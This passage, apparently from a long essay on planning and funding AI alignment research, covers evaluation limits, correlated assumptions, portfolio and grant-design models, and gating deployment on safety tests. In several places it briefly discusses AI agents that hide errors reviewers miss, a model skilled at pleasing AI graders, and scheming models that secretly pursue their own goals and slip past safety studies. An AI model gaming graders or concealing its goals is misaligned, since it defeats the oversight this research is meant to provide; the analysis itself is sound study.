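Anthropic chose both sets of problems because they had clear measures. In *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, Carlsmith (2025) argues that evaluation is the main obstacle to automating the rest of alignment research. Some research can be judged by whether a number goes up. In what he calls normal science, experts have to interpret experiments, but they can use new data and mathematics to correct their mistakes. Conceptual research, such as deciding which threats matter or whether a safety plan is sound, can't be corrected this way before people have to act on it. They can only think and argue about it, and they have a weak record of reaching agreement that way.

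Carlsmith is fairly optimistic about automating alignment experiments, which he thinks resemble normal science and run faster than experiments in biology. He also thinks that running many of them could help automate conceptual alignment research. For example, researchers could keep recent results in string theory out of a model's training data, then see whether physicists from other fields can use the model to reach the same results. If a method of checking the model's work succeeds there, people would have some reason to trust that method on questions whose answers nobody knows. He admits that such tests are harder to run in the subjects most like conceptual alignment research, such as philosophy, where experts often disagree about the answer.

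Companies have a commercial reason to improve evaluation, since they also want to automate product design and medical research. Carlsmith finds this only slightly reassuring. A flawed experiment on capabilities usually wastes a company's time and money, whereas a flawed safety assessment could lead it to release a dangerous system.

Current models seem to have the uneven abilities this argument would predict. In *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (November 2026), the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz wrote that GPT-6.2 Astra solves extremely hard problems but struggles to work out what the user wants. He also found it very good at producing what an AI grader would rate highly. This is one reviewer's judgement of one model, and OpenAI has promised to make later models easier to work with.

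In *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute (2026) worry that AI agents will make errors that nobody notices, even when the agents are not trying to deceive anyone. If developers train agents on human approval, the agents learn to avoid only the mistakes that reviewers catch. The researchers list choosing between research directions as one of the tasks that people supervise badly. Their example is the aether, a medium that was supposed to carry light waves. Nineteenth-century physicists widely accepted it without supporting evidence, and gave it up only after an experiment in 1887 and Einstein's theory of 1905.

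Physicists were wrong about the aether for decades without serious harm. Alignment researchers may have less time to correct a mistake, because a company could act on it by deploying a misaligned system. The August experiment doesn't refute this argument, since Chen and colleagues deliberately chose failures that a benchmark could score.

### More papers or better tests?

AI systems that do research could make an unproductive direction look productive by making results easier to produce. For example, in a week, agents might produce hundreds of sparse autoencoder (SAE) designs with lower reconstruction error, each with a competent paper, without making SAEs any more useful. A steady flow of results is some evidence that a direction is viable when results are hard to produce, but much weaker evidence when agents can produce them on request.

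Agents may also crowd into directions that are already popular. In the August experiment, 98% of the methods for sycophancy used one published technique, and 95% of those for power seeking used one family of techniques. In the April experiment, agents without assigned starting points quickly settled on similar ideas and made much less progress than agents that were each given a different starting point, even a vague one. Chen and colleagues found no link between the variety of ideas and the scores, perhaps because the literature already contained good methods for their ten problems. Crowding would do more harm on a problem where the popular approach is wrong.

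Papers that share an assumption can also create false confidence, which Bowkis and colleagues regard as one of the main dangers. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a new model is equally likely to be safe or to be scheming, meaning that it secretly pursues its own goals. A study clears a safe model 80% of the time and a scheming one 40% of the time. If ten independent studies all clear the model, the chance that it is scheming falls to

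0.4¹⁰ / (0.4¹⁰ + 0.8¹⁰) ≈ 0.1%.

Now suppose all ten studies rely on the same assumption, which has a 10% chance of being false, and that if it is false, they clear scheming models as often as safe ones. The chance that the model is scheming is then about 9%. Another thousand studies built on the same assumption could not bring it below 9%, but one good test of the assumption could.

The best reply is that agents also make such tests easier to run. Wen, Qiu and colleagues suggest that researchers could ask agents how well a direction would turn out after a given amount of computing. Agents also record every failed attempt, while people rarely publish theirs, so the next team could search the records before repeating one. If agents worked ten times as fast as people, researchers would also find out sooner whether a slow direction is viable. Two years without success would lower the chance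 that it is viable from 40% to 8%, whereas people would need 20 years of work to learn as much.

This reply is convincing for tests with a known answer, such as comparing a method with a baseline or finding a planted fault. It is weaker when one agent has to judge another's reasoning, because agents that share training data and weights may share blind spots. Bowkis and colleagues propose measuring this by having some agents hide errors in a collection of papers while people try to find them with the help of other agents. This would show which kinds of error go undetected, at least among errors that agents can invent on purpose.

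### Forecasts of faster research

In August 2025 METR and the Forecasting Research Institute published a pilot survey on how much AI might accelerate AI progress in general. They asked eight experts on AI forecasting and ten "superforecasters", people with excellent forecasting records on other subjects, about the chance of a threefold acceleration before 2029. This meant that "effective compute" would grow as much in some two-year period as it did in the six years from 2018 to 2024. Effective compute combines growth in computing power with improvements in algorithms. If a developer uses twice as much computing power and its algorithms need half as much for the same result, effective compute has grown fourfold.

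The median answer was 20% among the experts and 8% among the superforecasters. Both groups then answered again, supposing that AI systems had outperformed human researchers on open-ended projects lasting a month. The medians became 20.5% and 18%, so this evidence would remove most of the disagreement between the groups. Superhuman scores on RE-Bench, whose tasks take about a day, would have changed the forecasts little, since many respondents already expected them by 2027.

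These medians are fragile because there were only 18 respondents, and individual answers to several questions differed by several orders of magnitude. The two groups also disagreed about the consequences. For each of four extreme events, such as global energy use halving or doubling within a year, the experts' median probability was above 18%, while the superforecasters' was below 0.5%. The survey predates the mathematical results of 2026, which might have changed many of the answers.

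None of the questions were about alignment, which a general acceleration could help or hurt. In the model where researchers solve λ problems per year and μ new ones appear, an acceleration could raise both rates. The table starts from the earlier example of five open problems, with λ = 0.5 and μ = 0.25, and assumes that μ grows in proportion to the speed of AI progress.

| AI progress | Alignment research | Mean time to clear all problems | Standard deviation |
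|---|---|---|---|
| Current speed | Current speed | 20 years | 15.5 years |
| 3 times as fast | 3 times as fast | 6.7 years | 5.2 years |
| 3 times as fast | 2 times as fast | 20 years | 23.7 years |
| 3 times as fast | 1.5 times as fast | Infinite | Undefined |

If alignment research and AI progress speed up equally, alignment research finishes sooner and the date is easier to forecast. If alignment research becomes twice as fast and AI progress three times as fast, the average wait is the same as before, but the date is harder to forecast. The ratio between the two rates matters more than either rate alone, and METR's survey had no question about it.

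Chen and colleagues give a reason to expect alignment research to gain less. Their agents could try hundreds of methods because each took half an hour to train and could be scored on a fixed benchmark. Some of the most important failures may appear only after an AI agent has worked for days, and researchers may need many such runs to see one. Chen and colleagues suggest training one AI model to predict which experiments are worth running and another to predict what new failures the next generation of models will have. The second model would be especially useful because it would estimate μ. But it would have to learn from the few generations of models that exist so far, which may not have had the failures that are most important to predict.

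## How should research leaders and funders plan under this uncertainty?

Research leaders and funders have to commit people and money before anyone knows which directions will work or how soon developers will need the results. Many of their forecasts will be wrong, so they need plans that still do reasonably well when that happens.

### Spreading bets

The simplest precaution is to support several directions at once. If a funder backs five, each with a 10% chance of success, and they succeed or fail independently, the chance of at least one success is

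1 − 0.9⁵ ≈ 41%.

But directions that look different can depend on the same assumption, such as that methods which work on today's models will also work on much more capable ones. Suppose that this assumption has a 20% chance of being true and that, if it is, each of the five has a separate 50% chance of success. Each direction still has a 10% chance overall, but the chance of at least one success is only

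0.2 × (1 − 0.5⁵) ≈ 19%.

The table shows what a sixth direction would add to the five that share the assumption.

| Sixth direction | Chance of at least one success |
|---|---|
| None | 19.4% |
| 10% chance, same assumption | 19.7% |
| 2% chance, independent | 21.0% |
| 10% chance, independent | 27.4% |

An independent direction with only a 0.4% chance of success would add as much as a sixth direction with a 10% chance that shares the assumption. A funder who ranks proposals one at a time could easily miss this. To do better, someone has to work out what each direction assumes, and the researchers who know the directions best may disagree. An early test of the shared assumption could also be very valuable, since there is an 80% chance that it is false, and learning this would free all five teams for other work.

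The philosopher Kitcher (1990), in *The Division of Cognitive Labor*, asked how many people should work on each approach. He imagined chemists who want to find the structure of a molecule. They all agree that one method is more promising, so they all use it, although the group would do better if some of them used the other. Suppose that only one of the two methods can succeed, and that n people working on method i have a pᵢ(1 − e^(−kn)) chance of success, where k measures how quickly extra people help. With N researchers in total, the best number to put on method 1 is

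n = (kN + ln p₁ − ln p₂) / 2k.

For example, if p₁ is 0.6, p₂ is 0.2 and k is 0.05, then 61 out of 100 researchers should use the better method and 39 the worse one. That gives a 74% chance of success, compared with 60% if everyone uses the better method. If there are 21 or fewer researchers, all of them should use the better method.

Kitcher also considered methods that need a critical mass of people. In his formula, a team with a share x of the people it needs has 3x² − 2x³ of its full chance of success. If each of five independent directions needs 20 people to reach its 10% chance, a field of 100 can fully staff all five and have a 41% chance that at least one succeeds. If each needs 100 people, a team of 20 has only about a 1% chance, and all five together have about 5%. Putting all 100 people on one direction would then double the chance of success to 10%. Spreading people across directions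 is therefore good advice only if small teams can make real progress.

### Where do the people and money go now?

Public figures on staffing and funding are incomplete. Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety's *Pragmatic interpretability* (2025) estimates that 30–60 people work full-time on applying simple interpretability tools to concrete safety problems. MATS's *Coefficient Giving — Technical AI Safety* states that Coefficient Giving's technical AI safety team made more than $150 million in grants in 2025. The funder, formerly called Open Philanthropy, recorded $28 million in technical safety grants in 2024, 68% of which went to evaluations and benchmarking, according to Longterm Wiki's *All Source Checks* (2026).

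Some AI safety funding is concentrated in a few places. Manifund's *Regranting in 2026* reports that Coefficient Giving's largest AI safety grant gave one research organisation $160 million, about as much as its technical team gave in total in 2025. The UK government's Alignment Project has spread its money more widely, awarding over £27 million to more than 60 projects in its first round, with up to £1 million for each, according to the UK AI Security Institute. The projects come from eight countries, and OpenAI contributed £5.6 million, according to the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development*.

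These figures cover different years and categories, so nobody can add them up into a single portfolio. They also don't show which projects share assumptions. Assumptions could differ between two evaluation projects or be shared by five projects with different labels.

Better figures would help researchers as well as funders. Strevens (2003), in *The Role of the Priority Rule in Science*, argued that giving all the credit to whoever makes a discovery first helps to spread scientists over research programmes, because a scientist who joins a crowded project has little chance of being first. But this works only if scientists know what everyone else is doing. Muldoon and Weisberg (2011), in *Robustness and Idealization in Models of Cognitive Labor*, simulated 500 scientists who chose between two equally valuable projects, one of which was harder and needed more people. When the scientists could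 see all their colleagues' choices, most worked on the harder project, which was close to the best arrangement. When they could see only about 37% of their colleagues, most chose the easier one, and when they could see fewer than about 13%, nobody worked on the harder one.

A field can also concentrate on easy problems in this way, even if its members don't prefer easy work. A public list of the number of researchers and amount of funding in each alignment direction would be a cheap remedy. It would not help much if researchers chose their topics for other reasons, such as which jobs were available.

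### Can researchers share results too quickly?

Sharing results, as opposed to plans, can lead researchers to abandon a good method too early. Zollman (2007) simulated researchers choosing between an old method that works half the time and a new one whose success rate they don't know. Each researcher uses whichever method seems better and learns from their own results and those of their contacts. If everyone sees the same run of bad luck, they may all drop the new method, and then nobody produces the results that would correct the mistake. Groups whose members had fewer contacts took longer to agree but were more often right.

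A small example shows why. Suppose that a new method works 60% of the time. Three teams each try it ten times, and will drop it if it works in fewer than half of the trials. If they pool their 30 results, there is a 10% chance that they all drop it. If each team looks only at its own ten results, it has a 17% chance of dropping the method, but the chance that all three do so is

0.17³ ≈ 0.5%.

At least one of the three teams will almost certainly keep using the method, and it may later convince the others. But there is a 42% chance that at least one team will wrongly drop the method.

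*The Epistemic Benefit of Transient Diversity* (Zollman, 2009) uses research into the cause of stomach ulcers as its historical example. An influential 1954 study wrongly convinced researchers that bacteria could not live in the stomach, and they did not seriously return to the idea that bacteria cause ulcers until the 1980s.

Zollman's simulations are not a good reason for alignment researchers to talk to one another less. *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor, 2017) reran them with many different settings. Limiting communication helped only when there were few researchers, they collected little data at a time and the new method was barely better than the old. In Zollman's original simulations, the new method worked 50.1% of the time and the old one 50%. On easier problems, limiting communication just slowed everyone down.

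Some alignment directions do have few researchers and noisy results, so the danger is real. But a funder can deal with it with fewer drawbacks than secrecy has, by paying one or two teams to continue with a direction after most people have left. The main drawback is that most of those teams will be working on something hopeless. Secrecy could also keep alignment researchers from ever agreeing, because they already have strong opposing opinions. Zollman found that either limited information or very strong opinions can keep a group pursuing several approaches, but that a group with both never comes to agree.

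### Funding in stages or for the long term

A funder can pay for a direction in stages and stop if the work misses criteria that both sides agreed in advance, or it can award a long grant and leave the researchers alone. The better choice depends largely on how well reviewers can recognise a good direction early. Suppose each direction costs £1 million a year for four years and has an independent 10% chance of success. The table compares three ways to spend about £20 million.

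| Plan | Directions started | Chance of at least one success |
|---|---|---|
| Four-year grants | 5 | 41% |
| Review after one year that stops 70% of bad directions and 20% of good ones | 10 | 57% |
| Review after one year that stops 70% of bad directions and 60% of good ones | 10 | 34% |

With the better review, 35% of directions continue past the first year, so each costs £2.05 million on average and the funder can start twice as many. The worse review saves just as much money but ends most of the good directions. Reviewers could easily end good directions that are slow to produce results, so the funder should schedule the review according to how soon a good direction would produce intermediate results.

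Stopping criteria have to be as specific as any other written prediction. A funder and a research team could agree, for example, that if a new detector doesn't beat a well-tuned linear probe on data the team has never seen by a named date, the remaining money goes to another direction. Because grant reviewers are poor at ranking good applications, funding a small first stage is probably a better way to choose among projects than using a longer application form.

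The best-known evidence for long grants comes from the Howard Hughes Medical Institute (HHMI), which funds American biologists. In the 1990s, it typically appointed them for five years at a time. It was lenient at the first review, let scientists change projects freely and gave two more years of funding to those it dropped. In *Incentives and Creativity*, Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso (2009) compared 73 scientists whom HHMI appointed in 1993–1995 with winners of early-career prizes who mostly relied on NIH grants. After adjusting for differences in their earlier records, they estimated that HHMI's support raised the number of papers by 39% and the number among the most cited 1% by 97%. HHMI scientists also had 35% more flops, meaning papers that did worse than anything they had published before, as one would expect if they were taking bigger risks.

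The output of the two groups began to diverge only after four or five years, so someone who evaluated the programme after three would have seen no benefit. But HHMI also gave its scientists more money, and its judges may have been good at spotting people who were about to do exceptional work. HHMI scientists did not publish more papers per dollar. According to the blog Nintil, the effect may be too good to be true, and a programme for a small elite is unlikely to work on a larger scale.

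*Money, Time, and Grant Design* (Myers and Tham, 2023) found much smaller effects. Myers and Tham asked professors across the United States how a hypothetical grant would change their research, and varied the grant's size and length at random. This avoids selection bias, although people may not behave as they predict. Longer grants made only tenured professors more willing to take risks. Changing a grant's size or length by 15–30% changed the share of professors choosing any given strategy by only one or two percentage points. On average, professors would have given up only about $50,000 for an extra year.

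Those results may not carry over to new alignment researchers, many of whom rely on six-month grants. Extending such a grant to two years would quadruple its length, a far bigger change than 30%. But few of these researchers have tenure, so a longer grant may not be enough to make them bolder. Guaranteeing some money after a failed project, like HHMI's two extra years of funding, might encourage more risk-taking.

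*Exploit or Explore?* (Zhuo, 2022) provides evidence that moving quickly between projects is valuable. It studied structural biology laboratories on which the NIH spent $1.3 billion over 16 years to find the shapes of proteins. Each protein was a separate project, and 98% of experimental trials failed. The laboratories tried 71% of the proteins only once and fewer than 4% more than ten times. Their choices closely fitted a simple rule, which scores each project by its expected payoff plus a bonus for uncertainty and selects the projects with the highest scores. The bonus shrinks as the laboratories learn more about a project. In simulations without the bonus, output was 51% lower and citations were 57% lower.

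The exact percentages depend on Zhuo's model, and alignment teams cannot run hundreds of thousands of cheap trials with clear outcomes. The study is still good evidence that a high failure rate can be a sign of sensible exploration.

HHMI's scientists and these laboratories both had fairly secure funding and could drop a project quickly, which makes the choice between staged funding and long grants less stark. An alignment funder could support a team for five years and let the team set stopping criteria for each of its directions. But the funder would then have less control over its portfolio, and several teams with complete freedom might all choose the same popular direction.

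### When to pay for research far from existing knowledge

In *A Quest for Knowledge*, Carnehl and Schneider (2022) used a mathematical model to work out when ambitious questions deserve support. They placed research questions along a line, where the answer to one helps researchers guess the answers to its neighbours. A discovery very close to existing knowledge adds little, and one very far away is too isolated to be of much immediate use, so the most useful question for now is at a medium distance. A "moonshot", meaning any question farther away than that, can still be worthwhile because later researchers can fill in the gap, guided by known answers on both sides.

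In Carnehl and Schneider's model, moonshots are worth funding only if the funder is patient and research is neither very cheap nor very expensive. If research is cheap, later researchers do well without the moonshot, and if it is very expensive, they will probably fail to fill the gap between the moonshot and existing knowledge. In one example, a moonshot twice as far from existing knowledge as the most immediately useful question was worth funding if the funder valued a benefit one period later at more than about 60% of the same benefit now.

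A deadline affects alignment funders much as impatience does. Suppose each period lasts two years and every year there is a 25% chance that further results will come too late. Benefits one period later are then worth 0.75² ≈ 56% as much, just below the 60% threshold. If the yearly chance is 10%, they are worth 81%, and the moonshot is a good investment. The threshold depends on the costs in that example, so it doesn't carry over directly to real funding decisions. But the model suggests that people who expect AGI very soon should fund fewer moonshots than people who expect it later.

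Carnehl and Schneider also found that funders have to reward moonshots after they succeed, because even researchers whose costs were fully covered in advance would choose a question closer to existing knowledge. A prize for solving a specified alignment problem would be such a reward, and the Alignment Research Center's contest for ways to train an honest reporter came close. Prizes work badly if nobody can tell whether a solution is correct, which is common in alignment. The model also assumes that everyone can recognise an answer and that neighbouring questions have related answers, and it doesn't fit well when a new theory changes which questions people ask.

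### Looking back at old grants

To improve their choices, funders need to find out what happened to earlier grants. Sempere (2021) tried to do this for the Long-Term Future Fund, which gives grants to reduce risks to humanity's future, including some for alignment research. *2018-2019 Long-Term Future Fund Grantees* covers 23 grants, worth $803,650 in total, which Sempere looked up at least two years after the fund had made them.

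| Outcome | Grants | Share of money |
|---|---|---|
| More successful than expected | 6 | 22% |
| As successful as expected | 5 | 18% |
| Less successful than hoped | 3 | 10% |
| Unsuccessful | 3 | 13% |
| Very little information | 6 | 36% |

Eleven grants met or exceeded expectations. The success rate was between 48% and 74%, depending on how many of the six unclear grants succeeded. The review is only weak evidence about alignment research, because the grants also paid for things like educational videos and a community centre in Moscow. Sempere relied on quick internet searches and left out five grants because of possible conflicts of interest. He also had to judge for himself what the fund had expected. When he followed up on some of the grants that seemed to have produced nothing, he learned that a few had produced results that were unpublished or hard to find.

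Even so, people in the review who had already done similar work seemed to do much better than those who had not. Sempere was surprised that neither the fund nor one of its large donors had already done such a review.

No comparable public review of Coefficient Giving's technical safety grants seems to exist, although Coefficient Giving now spends far more. The UK's Alignment Project awarded its first grants in February 2026, so it is too early to judge most of their results. Manifund, which lets selected individuals award its grants, argued while raising money in 2026 that "looking at a few successes can prove the value" of its programme. Its example was a $143,000 grant in 2023 to start Timaeus, which later became part of the organisation that received the $160 million.

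Manifund's argument is partly right, because a single great success can justify many failures. But the $160 million shows that Timaeus helped convince another funder, not that it made AI safer. A list of successes also leaves out any grants that did harm and cannot show whether the successful projects would have found funding elsewhere.

A better review would start when the funder awards the grant. Staff would write down the result they hope for and its probability, and an outsider would later check a random sample of grants. To learn whether the grants made a difference, the funder could choose by lottery among applications that reviewers rate about equally, then compare the funded and unfunded applicants. The lottery would barely lower the quality of the funded work, since reviewers can hardly tell such applications apart. But the comparison needs many grants. To have an 80% chance of detecting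 that funding raises the success rate from 20% to 30%, a funder would need about 290 applicants in each group. Funding 290 applicants would take nearly five rounds the size of the Alignment Project's first round, so several funders would probably have to combine their data.

### Paying people to report failures

In Carnehl and Schneider's model, researchers cannot tell those who come later about their failures. Once one researcher fails, the next tries the same question in the same way and also fails, so knowledge stops growing. Real researchers differ from one another more than those in the model, but they do repeat one another's unpublished failures.

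Reporting a failure can be worthwhile even if it helps few people. If the report takes two weeks to write and would save another team three months, it saves time on average as long as it has at least about a 15% chance of reaching such a team. But the benefit goes to others, while the team that writes the report loses two weeks. Funders could correct this by paying for the extra time and by counting a clear negative result as a success when the team next applies.

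The ulcer story shows a risk of this policy, since the study that misled researchers was itself a negative result. If a team tests an idea badly, reporting that it failed can do more harm than publishing nothing. Authors should explain which versions they tried and what might still work, as Google DeepMind's team did when it reported disappointing results with sparse autoencoders. Funders should also pay to replicate the negative results that have persuaded many people to leave a direction. Replicating every result would be wasteful because most don't change anyone's plans.

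Outside review takes little time compared with the work it might save. If two outsiders each spend two days questioning a team of four that has worked for six months, they spend less than 1% as much time as the team has. A researcher on a later MIRI project said he would have left sooner if he had heard an outsider's objections earlier. Teams with secret results could ask reviewers to sign a confidentiality agreement. The reviewers should include someone who doubts the direction, but the team should not have to stop just because that person still has doubts.

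### Plans that do not need success by a certain date

Even a good portfolio may not produce a solution before developers build the systems that need one. In the earlier example of a problem that needs five insights in sequence, each taking two years on average, researchers who start now have a 56% chance of solving it within ten years. If they start two years late, the chance falls to 37%. If they start now and developers postpone those systems by two years, the chance rises to 71%.

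This is a reason to start serial work early, even when other projects promise quicker results. But early theorists may work on the wrong problem, and better AI models may soon do the same work much faster. A reasonable compromise is to keep a few small teams on the longest sequences of work and judge them by their intermediate results.

Developers can also make deployment depend on research progress. In this example, a company that will deploy a system in exactly ten years has a 44% chance of deploying it before anyone has solved the problem. If it promises to wait for a solution, it avoids that risk but accepts a 10% chance of waiting more than 16 years. If the problem turns out to need 20 insights, the average wait is 40 years. Supporters can say that this rule protects people even when the forecast is badly wrong. Critics can reply that a long delay withholds the benefits of AI, and that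 a less careful competitor may not wait.

The rule is also only as good as the safety test. If an unsafe system has a 20% chance of passing and the company can make small changes and try again, the system has a 67% chance of passing at least once in five independent attempts. A serious rule would therefore limit the number of attempts, or use new tests each time and count earlier failures as evidence. It would also state in advance what result would permit deployment, because a company that has already built a valuable system has a strong reason to accept weak evidence.

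Slowing AI development as a whole is a more drastic option, and MIRI turned to policy partly to argue for it. Whether it would help depends on what else slows down. In the earlier model, researchers start with five open problems and solve 0.5 a year, while new AI systems bring 0.25 new ones a year, so the average time to clear them all is 20 years. If AI progress slows to half its speed and alignment research does not, the average falls to

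5 / (0.5 − 0.125) ≈ 13 years.

If AI progress and alignment research both slow to half their speed, it rises to 40 years, and alignment researchers have gained nothing relative to AI progress. Alignment research could slow this way if researchers lost access to the new models they test their methods on. A slowdown would therefore work best if researchers could keep studying the most capable existing models and funders kept paying them. Its costs could still be large, and no single company could impose it on its rivals.

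Funders and research leaders can pay for the tests needed to decide when a company should deploy a system or whether governments should slow AI development, though most of them cannot make those decisions themselves. They can also agree on passing standards before anyone knows whose system will fail.
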